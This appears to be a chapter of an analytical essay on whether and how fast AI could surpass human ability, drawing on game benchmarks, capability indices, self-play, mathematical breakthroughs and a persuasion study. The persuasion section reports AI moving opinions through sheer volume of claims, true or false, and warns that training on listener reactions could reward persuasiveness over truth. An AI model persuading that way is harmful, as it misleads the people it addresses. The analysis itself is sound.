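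The AI researcher François Chollet gave a more mathematical version of the objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method does better than any other on average over all possible problems. For example, if all five-digit sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, then 0, 1, 0, 1 is as likely to be followed by 0 as by 1, and being clever doesn't help you guess which. Chollet concluded that intelligence is always specialized for some kinds of problem, and that human intelligence is specialized for human life.

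But the world has regularities, unlike a random choice among all possible sequences, and a mind that finds them can do better on nearly every problem people care about. The Legg-Hutter measure builds in this assumption by giving simple worlds more weight. If human intelligence is specialized for human life, machines should have more room to surpass it at work such as designing proteins, which our ancestors never had to do.

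Kelly also asks why humans couldn't already be at the limit, since every physical quantity we know of is finite. But a finite limit can still be far away. The speed of light, for example, is more than 20 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are close to the limit of intelligence, but also little reason to think that the limit must be far beyond us.

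### Can people already understand everything?

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that machines can think faster and remember more than people, but denies that they can have a higher kind of understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers. He thinks a person can in principle understand anything that any other mind can, just as an ordinary computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. If he is right, superintelligence would differ from us only in speed and memory, and people could make up some of that difference by writing things down and using computers.

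Matrix multiplication gives him some support. An AI found the method with exponent 9/4, and Shpilka explained it to other researchers within weeks. But explaining a result is easier than finding it, and people had been looking for a better method since 1969.

Speed and memory alone can also make an enormous difference. Suppose a chess program examines 100 million positions in one second. A person who worked through them on paper, at one a minute without sleeping, would take 190 years to choose the same move. That person could in principle play as well as the program, but would run out of time in every timed game.

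Deutsch's conclusion also leaves out the ability to choose what to try. Two chess programs can run on the same computer, with the same memory, and be hundreds of rating points apart because one is better at judging which moves to examine. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that brute-force search fails at nearly every serious problem, and that breakthroughs come from better ways to narrow the search. Deutsch could reply that people can learn any better method once someone discovers it. That may be true of a rule that fits in a book, but nobody can learn a method that consists of billions of numbers inside a neural network. His argument is a good reason to doubt that some truths are permanently beyond human understanding, but it doesn't limit how far ahead of us a machine could be at finding them.

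### How useful would more intelligence be?

Even if intelligence can go much higher, it might not achieve much more. Walsh makes an argument from diminishing returns, but it is mostly about how hard it is to improve AI itself. If the first improvement adds half of a system's original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the system never exceeds twice its original intelligence. He also cites what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake: the more scientists understand about nature, the more specialized knowledge they need for the next step.

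Kelly applies the objection to practical results, using the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no AI could work out how cells age by reading everything ever written about biology, because the necessary experiments haven't been done. Hutter similarly argues that an agent that thinks faster than its surroundings change has more time to consider each observation, but that there may be a limit to how much it can learn from the same information.

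Kelly is right that experiments take time, but intelligence also affects how many are needed. Suppose a research project needs 100 experiments, one after another, and each takes a month to plan and a month to run. The project lasts 200 months. A machine that plans instantly but runs the same experiments would still take 100 months. If it also chose experiments so well that it needed only 20, it would finish in 20 months. The possible improvement over human choices depends on the field, and in most fields nobody has measured it.

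The returns to more intelligence also depend on the competition. Once a weather forecaster is close to the two-week limit, more intelligence adds only hours to the forecast. But a trader who predicts prices slightly better than everyone else can make a fortune, even if the predictions are still poor. Similarly, chess programs still made many mistakes when they began beating world champions, and they won because the champions made more.

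## How quickly does AI cross the range of human ability?

If all human brains are nearly alike, an AI that matches an ordinary person might need only a little more work to match the best one. Yudkowsky's scale of minds puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, uses this reasoning to suggest that if AI matched a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein on January 2. If the reasoning is right, AI will surpass everyone almost as soon as it reaches human level. AI has already gone from beginner to champion at several tasks, so we can compare the claim with those cases.

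### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, has estimated when programs reached the level of a human beginner at various tasks and when they reached or approached the top human level.

| Task | Beginner level | Top level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| Checkers | About 1956, and by 1961 at the latest | 1994 | About 38, and at least 33 |
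| StarCraft, a video game | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 |
| Naming objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A human beginner has an Elo rating of about 800. AI Impacts says a program had that rating in 1957, based on an unsourced diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The end date is better supported. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall, so AI Impacts uses 2006, when a program called Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov, the highest-rated person, was rated 2851. AI Impacts' older overview, *The range of human intelligence*, gives roughly forty years because it counts only the climb from 1300 to 2800.

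Chess programs crossed the human range gradually and did not slow down after leaving it. The best programs gained about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020, when the record rating was 3558.

Go programs took three decades to get from beating human beginners to beating the best players, but they crossed the last part of that range in months. In September 2015, no program had ever beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Alexander once cited this as evidence for Yudkowsky's view. But Grace (2020) points out in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987. She dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and a later version won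 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten him.

The other dates are less certain. For checkers, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts with a program that Arthur Samuel showed on television in 1956. How strong the program was is unclear, though by one account it could easily beat novices. The crossing ends with six draws between the program Chinook and Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases the start on private conversations with people who write programs for the game. At the other end, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so AlphaStar was probably not yet the best player in the world. It could also give commands faster than a person can, unless the rules limited its speed.

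ImageNet is the exception, because AI crossed the human range in only three years. Participants get five guesses at what a photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the beginner level at 19 percent, the median error rate of five people, including friends of the researchers. AlexNet beat that in 2012 with 15.3 percent. The top level is 5.1 percent, the error rate of one annotator who had studied the categories. A program reached 4.5 percent in 2015.

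Chess players study for decades, but hardly anyone practices naming ImageNet photographs. If thousands of people did it competitively for a living, the best of them might do much better than one trained annotator, and AI would then have taken longer to cross the human range. Practice may therefore explain why the human range in games is so wide. AI Impacts accepts that, for this reason, general intelligence might behave differently from games.

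There is little evidence from outside games. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists the group's five case studies, and four of them are about games. Games have ratings for everyone from beginners to champions, but most work does not. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a separate project on the same question, found that for some tasks researchers had compared programs only with experts, so nobody could tell when the programs passed everyone else.

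Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that programs started just below the level of an individual expert and still needed about ten years to reach it. So AI can take a long time to cross the last part of the human range in tasks other than games, too.

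### Breaking a machine and improving one

Grace thinks that nobody should have expected AI to cross the human range quickly, because repairing a machine is much easier than improving it. She estimates that a damaged rocket car needs an afternoon of repairs to reach full speed, while the first car to exceed two miles an hour needs about two centuries of improvement to go that fast. If harmful mutations hold most people back, an ordinary brain is like the damaged rocket car, but an AI at the same level is more like the early car.

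A reader asked Grace whether computers might quickly become better examples of the same design. She replied that the best AI is by definition the best that anyone has designed, and that it would be strange for a field with so many researchers to have a good design but only broken copies of it. This reply has held up less well than the rest of her argument. OpenAI's GPT-3 had nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but more than a hundred times as many weights, and it could do far more. A design can evidently have a lot of unused potential when it first appears, which developers can realize by spending more money.

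People with similar bodies can also perform very differently. AI Impacts notes that the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their legs work the same way. The differences can be even larger in intellectual work. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American university students, a third of the contestants scored zero and somebody scored 100. A 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. AI Impacts can't say how much of this variation comes from general ability and how much from training or motivation.

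### Alexander's attempts at a reconciliation

Alexander found both Yudkowsky's reasoning and Grace's data convincing, and tried to reconcile them. Mutations didn't seem enough to him, because they explain why people differ but not why the difference between an average person and Einstein should be large compared with the difference between a mouse and an average person.

Progress in self-driving cars seems to count against one reason chess may be a bad test, which is that the brain did not evolve for it and most people use very little of the brain's power when they play. The worst players would then be about as bad as anyone can be, and a program would have to improve across the whole range of ability. If this is right, AI should cross the human range quickly in tasks that do use the brain's built-in abilities, such as seeing and moving. Driving is one of these tasks, but in 2017 Alexander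 thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

Another possible explanation came from self-driving cars, which already had faster reflexes than people and never got lost, but coped badly with ice or with an animal in the road. Their overall performance fell within the human range only because it was an average of very good and very bad. Alexander thought this explanation was true but incomplete, because he was surprised that such averages fell inside the human range so often.

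A reader of Slate Star Codex pointed out that people hold contests between humans and machines only where both sides have a chance. They don't test accountants against spreadsheets or enter computers in elections. The tasks with a long record of close competition are the ones where AI spent a long time near human level, so a list of famous contests will make slow crossings look more typical than they are. This bias could also affect AI Impacts' cases, though programs did take decades to cross the human range in some of them.

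Another reader thought the old chess programs improved slowly because of their method. They mostly searched every possible sequence of moves up to some depth. If a position has 30 legal moves, looking one move further takes 30 times as much work. A computer that doubles in speed every two years needs about five doublings, or ten years, to gain that one move. Exponentially better hardware therefore produced only steady progress. AlphaGo improved much faster because it had learned which moves were not worth examining. On this view, the time AI takes to cross the human range depends on the method, so half a century of chess is weak evidence about programs that learn.

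Finally, Alexander suggested that Yudkowsky's drawing is wrong and the human range is enormous. He compared people to whales. Once evolution had found a way to make very large animals, two kinds of blue whale could differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. On his made-up scale, where a chimpanzee scores 20 and Einstein 200, an AI that took five years to match the chimpanzee would need another 45 to match Einstein at the same pace. He had no better explanation for the data, but was not confident in this one.

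### Human test-takers on Epoch's scale

Language models provide newer evidence, and most of it has nothing to do with games. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places groups of people on the kind of scale that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

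1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. This works much like the Elo formula, with benchmarks in place of opponents. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should get half the marks.

The lab collected published human scores on the same benchmarks and treated each group of people as another model. It then fitted a straight line to the scores of the best three models at each date to find when AI reached each group's level.

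| Group | Who they are | Ability | When AI reached them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Paid online workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Highly educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | Specialists, typically with a doctorate | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | Medalists, champions and the like | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

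On this scale, the top performer is as far above the expert as the expert is above the average person. AI needs about two years and five months to cross each gap, so going from average to top performance would take almost five years. That is ten times faster than in chess, but much slower than overnight.

These dates rest on few human scores, between two and four for most groups. The experts' level comes from two studies of the same science test, GPQA Diamond, and an estimate of how well experts would do on another test. The top performers' level comes from only two scores, both 90 percent, one by a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the other by a leading competitor in working out where photographs were taken. The lab's 95 percent interval for the last crossing, May 2027 to March 2028, doesn't include any uncertainty about how good top performers are.

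The lab also removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, and the results depend on this. The eight include common-sense questions and visual puzzles that are easy for people but were long hard for AI. With all 38 included, the average human ranks above the domain expert, because researchers mostly gave the easy puzzles to ordinary people and the hard science questions to experts. The formula counts a high score on a test that is hard for AI as a sign of great ability, but it gives experts no credit for puzzles they would have solved but weren't given. When the lab filled in perfect scores for experts on tests that ordinary people found easy, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human. Removing the eight benchmarks is therefore defensible, but it also excludes many of the tasks on which people were still ahead.

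One reader objected that the dates can't be right in any ordinary sense, since average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replied that real experts had taken these tests and done worse than the leading models. But it said a job involves ambiguity, other people and long stretches of work, which a test leaves out.

### Four scales instead of one

A new version of the analysis, from September 2026, addresses the puzzles by estimating four abilities for every person and model. Each benchmark can draw on several of them, much as an exam might test both algebra and essay writing. The groups of benchmarks come from the statistics, and the analysts then name them. One of the four consists mostly of old question-and-answer tests that nobody has run on recent models, so we can't learn much from it about the present. The other three give very different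 results.

On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models are ahead of every human group. They score 94.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, against 81.2 percent for experts in the relevant field. Educated people from other fields scored 21.9 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. But remembering a great deal across a whole science helps on these tests. On one chemistry test, human experts scored 43 percent. Even models from 2023 come out ahead of people on this scale.

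On abstract puzzles, AI has probably passed the average person but still trails experts. If the trend continues, it will match the domain expert in spring 2027 and the top performer in mid-2028. On long practical tasks, such as fixing software, the best models matched the skilled generalist at the end of August 2026, and they would pass a committee of experts by mid-2027 if the trend continues.

These estimates need strong assumptions, because only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. The analysts had to assume, for example, that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even so, they ran the calculation ten times and got two different answers that fit the data equally well. In four of the runs, AI had not yet passed the average person on abstract puzzles but was about to overtake every human group on practical tasks. AI is further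 ahead in science than in puzzles in both answers, but the dates are much less certain.

### The trend and the November record

Epoch AI launched the ECI with nearly 40 benchmarks. Its scale is fixed by two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

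Progress has recently been faster still. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 168 in November, but Epoch's newsletter of November 11 reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, about five months ahead of that pace. Some of the difference may come from Epoch recalculating the index, which can shift older models' scores by a point or two.

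Some models have scores on both scales, which allows a rough conversion. Claude 3 Opus is just above the skilled generalist on the lab's scale and scores 126.5 on Epoch's, while GPT-5 scores 2.81 on the lab's scale and 150 on Epoch's. One unit on the lab's scale therefore equals about 18 or 19 ECI points, which would put the top performer at about 182. Fable 5.2 is 8 points below that. At 14 points a year, AI would reach the top performer's level around the middle of 2027, a few months earlier than the lab projected. This estimate relies on the top performer's two scores, which are weak evidence, and assumes that the lab's choice of benchmarks makes little difference.

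AI now improves much faster at some games than it did at chess, where progress took decades. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of runs. Those runs were at the game's basic difficulty, which is easy for the best human players.

None of these cases comes close to the overnight crossing in Alexander's example. Programs took decades to cross the human range in the classic games and about three years on ImageNet, and language models are taking perhaps five on technical tests. The evidence that the crossing has sped up is stronger than the evidence that the human range was always narrow. Yudkowsky could still be right about a different kind of AI, such as one that improves itself, but he can't infer that from the similarity of human brains.

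### Why there is no single crossing date

An AI's average score across several skills can pass human level at a time when none of its individual scores do. Suppose an AI overtakes the best people at mathematics in 2026 and at unfamiliar puzzles in 2028. Its combined score might pass human level in 2027, when it has been ahead in mathematics for a year and is still behind at puzzles.

AI can be better at one skill than at a closely related one. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had an overall ECI score of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. That 6-point gap equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. The gaps between skills are wider when AI is measured against people. AI has settled mathematical problems that no human expert could, so it is strange to wait until 2027 for it to pass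 the "top performer" level in that field.

Leading models still fall short of human employees at some ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models 11 tasks of the kind Epoch's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the marks on average. The next month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested their successors. These two models had the highest ECI scores, but neither met the standard for an employee.

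Hong and colleagues explain why AI does well on benchmarks before it can do work like this. Benchmark designers tend to choose questions that are easy to grade and that separate the newest models from older ones, and developers sometimes train models with the tests in mind. A real task also requires the model to find out what the employer wants and to use the office's tools, so a test that supplies all the necessary information in the question measures only part of what the task requires.

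AI has further to go in freelance work, but it is gaining quickly there too. The Remote Labor Index consists of paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent. By this measure, AI is still near the start of the human range, although it is more than halfway across on the technical tests.

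Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls the result "Jagged AGI". He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that the model almost meets this definition but still does parts of many tasks much worse than a person would. He adds that the weaknesses have become harder to describe because they are no longer mostly simple errors or made-up facts.

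An ASI has to greatly exceed the best people in virtually every field, so its arrival depends on the last few abilities to cross the human range. Those abilities also have the fewest human scores to measure against. They could delay ASI for years after the combined index has passed every human group. AI could also improve at them quickly, as it did at *Slay the Spire*, if they depend on skills that developers are already improving for other reasons.

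## Does learning from human work hold AI at human level?

Dependence on people could hold AI back near human level, even if physics allows far more. Language models learn from text that people wrote, that text is running out, and in many tasks a person has to decide which of the model's answers are good. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a strange coincidence if AI's limits fell close to human ability, but any of these three constraints could explain it.

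### Where a ceiling could come from

The simplest worry is that a perfect imitator is only as good as whatever it imitates. A program that always makes the move a chess beginner would make plays at a beginner's level, however much computing power went into training it.

The shortage of text is a separate problem. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. They expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032. Genewein and colleagues call this the data wall, and point out that models are growing faster than the supply of new text.

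Models can write more text, but training on it carelessly makes them worse. Suppose a word appears once in every million words, and a model writes half a million words to train its successor. That text will probably not include the word, so the successor can't learn it or pass it on. Over several generations, the unusual parts of the language disappear. Developers can avoid this by improving the text before they reuse it. For example, a model can spend a long time on a question, and its successor can learn from the finished answer. Simulations and practice tasks also provide training material. Genewein and colleagues therefore think the shortage may slow progress without stopping it.

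They take more seriously a hypothesis they call the abstraction barrier, which they credit to Alexander Lerchner, one of them. It holds that computation can rearrange existing concepts but can't discover fundamentally new ones, because discovery requires someone who experiences the world and connects it to symbols. Models trained on human writing inherit concepts such as force and cause from people who worked them out over centuries. If the hypothesis is right, a model might surpass people in speed and memory but would still be limited to human concepts.

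Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

Genewein and colleagues are probably right that a model trained only on what was known in Newton's time couldn't have arrived at general relativity, but Newton couldn't have either. Physicists took 228 years to get there from his *Principia*, and they relied on measurements that nobody could have made in his time. A fairer test would give the model the planetary observations that Newton's predecessors had and see whether it found his laws. The example is better evidence that science needs new observations than that models can't form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues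 partly accept this, since they say that anyone who proposes a new concept must test it against the physical world.

### How a model can surpass its teachers

Predicting text can be harder than writing it. Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a list of numbers followed by their prime factors. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and write "8,051 = 83 × 97", but a model given only the text up to the equals sign must find the factors to predict what comes next. Scientists learn a result by doing an experiment, whereas a model that predicts their paper has to guess the result. Perfect prediction would therefore take far more than human intelligence. Training won't necessarily produce perfect prediction, though, and Yudkowsky himself says that models obviously won't learn to factor large numbers this way.

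A model can also outperform the people it learns from by averaging out their mistakes. If eleven people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 92 percent of the time. Edwin Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in chess in their 2024 paper *Transcendence*. They trained a model only on games between players rated 1000 or lower. When it always chose the move to which it gave the highest probability, it played at a level of about 1500. By the Elo formula, it would score about 95 percent against the strongest players it learned from.

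But a model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them in the same way. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the games. Averaging removes mistakes that only some players make, but keeps those that all of them make. It also can't produce a move that none of the players would consider.

Search can, provided something recognizes a good answer. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in only one attempt out of 1,000. If it makes 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

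1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

If a program can check a model's answers, developers can train the model on the correct ones. It will then solve similar problems more often and can start on harder ones. Developers can't tell which answers to keep for training if nobody can check them.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero improved through this process without any human examples. It started with only the rules of the game and an untrained neural network. Given a position, the network estimates how promising each move is and who will win. A search then follows the promising moves several steps ahead, which usually leads to a better choice than the network's estimates alone. The program plays against itself in this way, and training adjusts the network so that its move estimates come closer to what the search found and its forecasts closer to how the games ended. The next search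 starts with better estimates, so it finds better moves still.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than the chess program Stockfish. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

DeepMind had already compared this method with imitation in Go. It trained one network on human experts' games and another, with the same design, through self-play. The first was better at predicting professionals' moves. Learning from human games also made it the stronger player at first but then limited its progress, and the self-play network was beating it after a day of training.

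AlphaZero also seems to have formed concepts that people didn't have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted patterns from its network that were absent from human games. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these patterns, and all four then became better at solving similar positions. Four players are a small sample, but the result counts against the claim that computation alone never produces new concepts. Lerchner could answer that a chessboard already consists of symbols, so AlphaZero didn't have to form concepts such as "bishop" from raw experience.

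Chess is also unusually easy to learn from. The rules let a program easily simulate millions of games and determine who won each one. Genewein and colleagues think a similar process could work for language models where a good simulation or a reliable check exists, but most jobs have neither.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning might only make a language model more reliable at things it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue et al., 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after such training, giving each model many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems when given hundreds.

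An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves problem A in ten attempts out of 100 and problem B in one. Afterward, it solves A in 90 and B in none. With only one attempt per problem, the trained model does much better. But with a few hundred attempts per problem, the original solves both, while the trained one solves only A. Training has made the model use its usual methods more often and stop using an unusual one that sometimes worked.

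Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia got a different result the same year in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the original model had never solved, however many attempts it made. The ceiling that Yue and colleagues found may therefore be due to short training runs rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The distinction also matters less as the number of attempts grows. A model that assigns some probability to every word will eventually write any text, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it would be odd to say that the model could prove it all along. If training turns a one-in-a-billion success into a routine one, the model's users have gained a new ability, whether or not a researcher would call it new.

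### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the best place to test whether AI is held at human level, because the problems are hard and a computer can check the proofs. Until the summer, AI's greatest successces in mathematics had come on questions posed by one twentieth-century mathematician, Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). It was therefore possible to think that AI did well only on an unusual kind of problem.

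One of these was the unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs. Erdős did better with a carefully scaled square grid and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so the maximum would grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, which no one had resolved in eighty years. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

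By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns transformations built from polynomials, such as the one that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). You can undo this one by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a transformation stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if that quantity is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial transformation can always undo the first. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Finding it therefore took some idea of where to look, though not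 necessarily a new concept.

On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results produced by an AI model across mathematics and theoretical computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent fully solve the problem and another 27 percent solve special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. A typical result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000.

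Humans contributed little to each result. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that a single AI agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell whether the other prompts contained useful hints. Mathematicians had also posed the problems and written the papers the model learned from.

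A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, came out the same day. The conjecture concerns long lists of requirements, each of which fixes the difference between two unknown numbers on a clock face. If all of them can be met, finding the numbers is easy, because you can guess one and work out the others from it. The conjecture is that once even a few have to fail, it is NP-hard to tell a list where 99 percent of the requirements can hold from one where barely 1 percent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. It follows that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard too.

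This is the clearest case of a new idea. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof's construction is completely new. Aaronson also writes that OpenAI's papers contain "clever new ideas" that people have yet to understand.

Other proofs reused human ideas in places where nobody had thought to try them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes his own trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems, and called both solutions "deeply creative".

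Sauer's example fits the idea that AI recombines human concepts, but it also shows why recombination needn't hold AI at human level. He cites the common wisdom that each mathematician has only a few tricks and reuses them again and again. If most human mathematics is recombination too, a machine that can use everybody's tricks has far more combinations to try than any person.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. The hypothesis implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits the proof to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with internal versions of Claude. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Because a person contributed more to this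 proof than to the October results, it is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, although the problem is more famous. OpenAI's October release had already included a weaker version, known as quasi-Riemann. Tim Santens, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had thought of quasi-Riemann as "complete science fiction".

djbinder also counted how much of mathematics these results cover. Of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often, 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. The count also answers the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which may need a lucky search more than a deep theory. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 21 percent, among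 OpenAI's 372.

These results show that a model trained on human work can do better than the people who produced it. They don't show whether AI can decide what is worth proving. Nicholas Williams points out in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians also have to think about which conjectures would be good. People posed all the famous problems on these lists. Mathematics also can't test the part of the abstraction barrier that concerns raw experience, because its objects, like chess pieces, are symbols from the start.

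### Persuasion

Researchers can measure whether an argument changed anyone's mind, even though no computer can prove that it is persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for British policy positions in online conversations. Listeners rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to research them.

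The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated did, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Most of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than the coached debaters did. It tied with them only when the experimenters made it write messages as short as a person's, and as slowly.

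The AI's advantage therefore came mainly from how much it wrote. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. That let it make about 37 factual claims in a conversation, compared with 12 when the experimenters slowed it down. Across all the groups, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

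The abstraction barrier would lead us to expect this, because the AI outperformed people through speed and knowledge and not, as far as the experiment shows, through a better kind of argument. But this ceiling is not very reassuring. When the AI asked for donations to Save the Children, the increase over a group that nobody had asked was more than three times what professional canvassers achieved. The AI's influence on opinion did fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, by which time the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable.

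The experiment also shows what can go wrong when people judge the answers. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. Training a model on such reactions could make it much more persuasive without making it any more truthful.

### Work that is hard to check

AI has progressed fastest on tasks where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI ability and found that progress on three of them sped up when developers introduced reasoning models. Those three consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can grade the answers and developers have concentrated their training.

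The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working machine-learning code for an unusual task, without outside tools. A computer grades WeirdML too, so the result doesn't show that easy checking explains the acceleration on the other measures. The result is equally consistent with models improving at whatever developers train them to do. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

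Better evidence comes from research projects that nobody can grade automatically. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. It relies mainly on an experiment that Sayash Kapoor helped to run, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). AI agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days to work on each, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers.

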